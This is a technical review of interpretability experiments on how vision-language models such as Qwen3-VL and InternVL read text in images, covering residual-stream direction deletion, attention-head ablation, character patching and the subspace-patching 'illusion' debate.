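A fairer test would delete the same text directions from the whole residual stream in one condition and only from the output of the chosen heads in the other. Deleting them from the output of all heads in the same layers would then show how much of the text signal comes from heads that were not chosen.

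### Different layers in different models

The most sensitive layer varied between models and image sets. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy and the layer where it occurred. OCRBench covers many kinds of printed and artistic text, and InfoVQA consists of questions about infographics. The directions always came from EgoTextVQA.

| Model | Decoder layers | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
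|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 69.6 (layer 18) | 30.8 (layer 30) | 22.0 (layer 4) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 62.4 (layer 26) | 20.0 (layer 26) | 72.0 (layer 26) |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 32 | 44.3 (layer 8) | 4.0 (layer 1) | 18.0 (layer 10) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 36 | 75.3 (layer 2) | 69.0 (layer 2) | 29.0 (layer 17) |

The directions transfer to new kinds of text, since every model lost accuracy on every dataset. The best layer transfers much less well. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it moved from the middle of the decoder to near the end for one dataset and near the start for another. Some of this may be noise, particularly where the largest loss was only four points.

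Steinberg and Gal attribute the differences between models to how the image enters the decoder. Qwen3-VL adds image features from several depths of the image encoder to its first few decoder layers, which could delay reading until the middle of the network. Phi-4 and InternVL receive all their image features at the input. The hypothesis is reasonable but rests on three model families that differ in many other ways. Qwen3-VL-2B doesn't fit it well, because its largest losses came just before the output, where a deletion may stop the model from outputting a word it has already read.

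To see whether deletion damaged other abilities, Steinberg and Gal tested counting (CountBench), spatial questions (EmbSpatial) and general questions about photographs (RealWorldQA). In Qwen3-VL-4B, deleting five directions from layers 17 to 19 left all three within five points of their original scores. InternVL's other abilities collapsed when the deletion was at layer 2:

| Deletion in InternVL3.5-4B | Reading accuracy lost | Counting | Spatial questions | General questions |
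|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.9 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| Layer 2, one direction | 68.0 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 42.0 |
| Layer 2, five directions | 54.6 | 29.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Layers 19 to 22, five directions | 73.2 | 78.4 | 65.5 | 65.0 |

They conclude that InternVL's early layers bind text tightly to the rest of the image. That fits the middle rows, although scores of 4% and 6% suggest that the model had largely stopped giving usable answers. They treat the layers in the last row only as a control, but deleting text there reduced reading performance as much as deleting it at layer 2 and hardly affected anything else. If the result is correct, text is separable in InternVL too, but later in the network. The experiment needs repeating, because deleting three directions from layers 17 to 24 lowered the score by only 29.9 points.

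The most sensitive layer was 17 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 18 in the 4B version. Deleting five directions had a weaker effect in the 8B version, where reading accuracy fell from 92.0% to 42.3%, than in the 4B version, where it fell to about 20%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the larger model's wider residual stream (4,096 dimensions instead of 2,560) holds text more redundantly. The deletion was also less selective in the 8B version. Removing five directions from layers 17 to 19 lowered its score on general questions from 72% to 58%, while the 4B version's score rose by one point.

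### Better counting without text

Deleting text information sometimes improved counting. In Qwen3-VL-4B, deleting five directions from layers 17 to 19 raised accuracy from 91.4% to 95.7%, and deleting three from layers 16 to 20 raised it to 98.3%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text competes with other visual information for room in the residual stream.

The gains are too unstable to support much theory. Steinberg and Gal report the change in counting accuracy twice for the same deletions, and the two lists differ. Deleting three directions from layers 17 to 20 raised accuracy by 2.1 points in one list and lowered it by 3.5 in the other. In Qwen3-VL-2B, deletion at layer 12 raised counting accuracy by 5.6 points, but deletion at layer 15 lowered it by 29.3. Picking the best of many layers will produce some gains by chance.

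The head ablation gives better evidence because it has a control. Switching off the 93 text-selective heads raised counting accuracy by 5.0 points, whereas switching off random heads lowered it by 6.8 points on average. A simple explanation is that the model sometimes takes a number printed in the picture as the answer. Testing the ablation separately on images with and without text would show whether this is the reason.

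Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, found that switching off attention heads can also improve language models. They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters each. For each task, they switched off every head in turn, picked the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every combination of up to three of those ten. On new examples, the best combination raised accuracy in all twelve pairings of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 improved from 70.4% to 83.5%.

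Some of the smaller gains, such as 1.6 points on a programming test with 500 problems, could be noise. But twelve gains out of twelve on new examples are hard to attribute to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues also proved that ordinary training can produce such heads in a simplified attention model with three heads. The model learns two tasks that share an input *U*, which it should ignore on task A and multiply by *a* on task B. Because the model has to use the same multiplier for both tasks, training settles on *a*/2. If *a* is 2, the multiplier is 1 and the average squared error is 1 on each task. Removing a head that carries only *U* lowers the error to 0 on task A but raises it to 4 on task B.

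Training from small random starting weights concentrates each input in one randomly chosen head. The two tasks have three inputs in total, so the chance that *U* shares its head with no other input is (2/3)², or 4/9. The model is far simpler than a VLM, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism explains the gains in their language models. But the intact model was the best compromise between the two tasks, so an improvement after ablation does not necessarily mean that training failed.

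Text heads could involve a similar trade-off. Reading a sign helps a VLM answer questions about the sign but may make it worse at counting objects. Hufe and colleagues found that switching off text heads in CLIP improved object recognition on images with misleading words. A test of whether heads are specific to reading should therefore weigh improvements on other tasks as heavily as declines, because both mean the heads were influencing those tasks.

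### Swapping the character a head reads

Deleting information shows how a model behaves without it, but not which heads carried it. Huangfu and colleagues addressed this with their character-swapping test in Qwen2-VL-2B, which used pairs of images that the model read correctly, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". The heads in this test were the 13 to 17 that ranked in the top 20 for both transcription and retrieval from plain text.

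When the model was about to write the 3, they replaced the value vectors at the patches showing it with those from the image of the 8 (the donor). If $u_A$ is a head's normal output before its output matrix, the patched output is

$$\tilde{u}_A = u_A + \sum_{j \in E} \alpha_j^A \left(V_j^B - V_j^A\right)$$

Here *E* contains the patches showing the character, $\alpha_j^A$ is the head's original attention to patch *j*, and $V_j^A$ and $V_j^B$ are the value vectors from the original and donor images. The attention weights stay fixed, so only the content changes. The table shows how much the logit of the donor image's character rose relative to that of the original image's character.

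| Content | Pairs | Chosen heads, at the character | Random heads, at the character | Chosen heads, at other patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 184 | 4.476 | 0.658 | 0.004 |
| Tables | 105 | 2.425 | 0.812 | −0.003 |
| Formulas | 128 | 2.498 | 0.168 | −0.003 |

Huangfu and colleagues made a convincing comparison with 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the chosen set. The chosen heads had 3 to 15 times as much effect. General damage would not consistently favour the donor's character, so these heads must carry information about which character is on the page. In tables, random heads still had a third of the effect, which suggests that many other heads carry some of this information.

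The near-zero shifts at other patches are weaker evidence than they look, because the two images differ in only one character. The value vectors at distant patches should be almost the same in both images, so swapping them changes almost nothing. The heads also probably pay little attention to those patches at that moment. A harder test would also change the character at the other location and check whether the heads ignore it until the model reaches it.

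The patch never changed the model's answer, but in the example with the 3 and the 8, it greatly changed the model's confidence. It closed 43% of the gap between the two logits, which raised the odds of the 8 against the 3 from about 1 in 144,000 to about 1 in 850.

This result shows only that the chosen heads cannot override the rest of the model, though Huangfu and colleagues take it to mean that the heads are not sufficient on their own. The image tokens still showed a 3, and more than 300 other heads still had access to it. Researchers could test whether the chosen heads can supply the character alone by painting the 3 out of the original image, so that no other head has a competing answer, and then patching the 8 into the chosen heads. Gandikota and colleagues ran a test closer to this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which nearly always named the right letter even when little besides the gaze heads could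 access the image.

### When a direction misleads

Working with directions instead of heads introduces a new risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a direction can change a model's answer even if the model never uses that direction. They illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x* through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

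The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third copies the input to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and researchers swap in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This direction therefore appears to be where the network stores the number, even though the swap left the third unit unchanged.

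Deletion can mislead in the same way. Deleting that direction from (*x*, 0, *x*) leaves (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output is 0 for every input. The number seems to be gone from the network, even though the third unit still holds it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They used gradient descent to find the direction that best switched the answer, first inside an MLP that earlier research had found unimportant and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead in logits. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

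| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The best direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot reach the output by itself, and swapping the whole MLP did not produce this effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream because everything written to a position passes through it, so no signal there can bypass the swap.

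Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees does the copying. Removing its disconnected part cut the effect of the swap by 80%, so by this check the correct answer would fail too. They also note that the MLP swap changed only about 4% of GPT-2's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Geiger is also an author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which suggests the disagreement was not too deep.

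In their reply, Wu and colleagues also looked for evidence about heads by searching for the direction in GPT-2 that encodes which name came first. Swapping the best direction in any single head of the key layer changed none of the answers, and swapping it across the two most important heads changed fewer than 20%. Swapping it in the layer's combined attention output changed about 48%. They conclude that the information is distributed across the heads. But swapping the direction in a head that supplied a modest share of the signal would also change no answers, so only measuring logits could show whether single heads carry a little of the information or none.

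The text directions that Steinberg and Gal deleted are less prone to this problem because they are in the residual stream and come from differences between natural and edited images, not from a search for the largest effect on the answer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its method on similar grounds. In the small network, principal component analysis would never select the second unit, because that unit never varies.

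Deleting information can still leave the model in an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions push activations outside their normal range, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They argue that this is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but misleading if it activates a pathway the model does not normally use.

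Suppose the residual stream has a value of 12 along the text direction when a sign is legible and 8 when the sign is painted out. Deletion sets the value to 0, a change three times as large as painting out the sign would cause. Setting it to 8 instead would remove the text signal and keep the stream close to a state the model normally produces. Steinberg and Gal already have the painted-out copies needed for this test. If reading still fell by about 70 points and the irregular results disappeared, the case that reading depends on these few directions would be much stronger.
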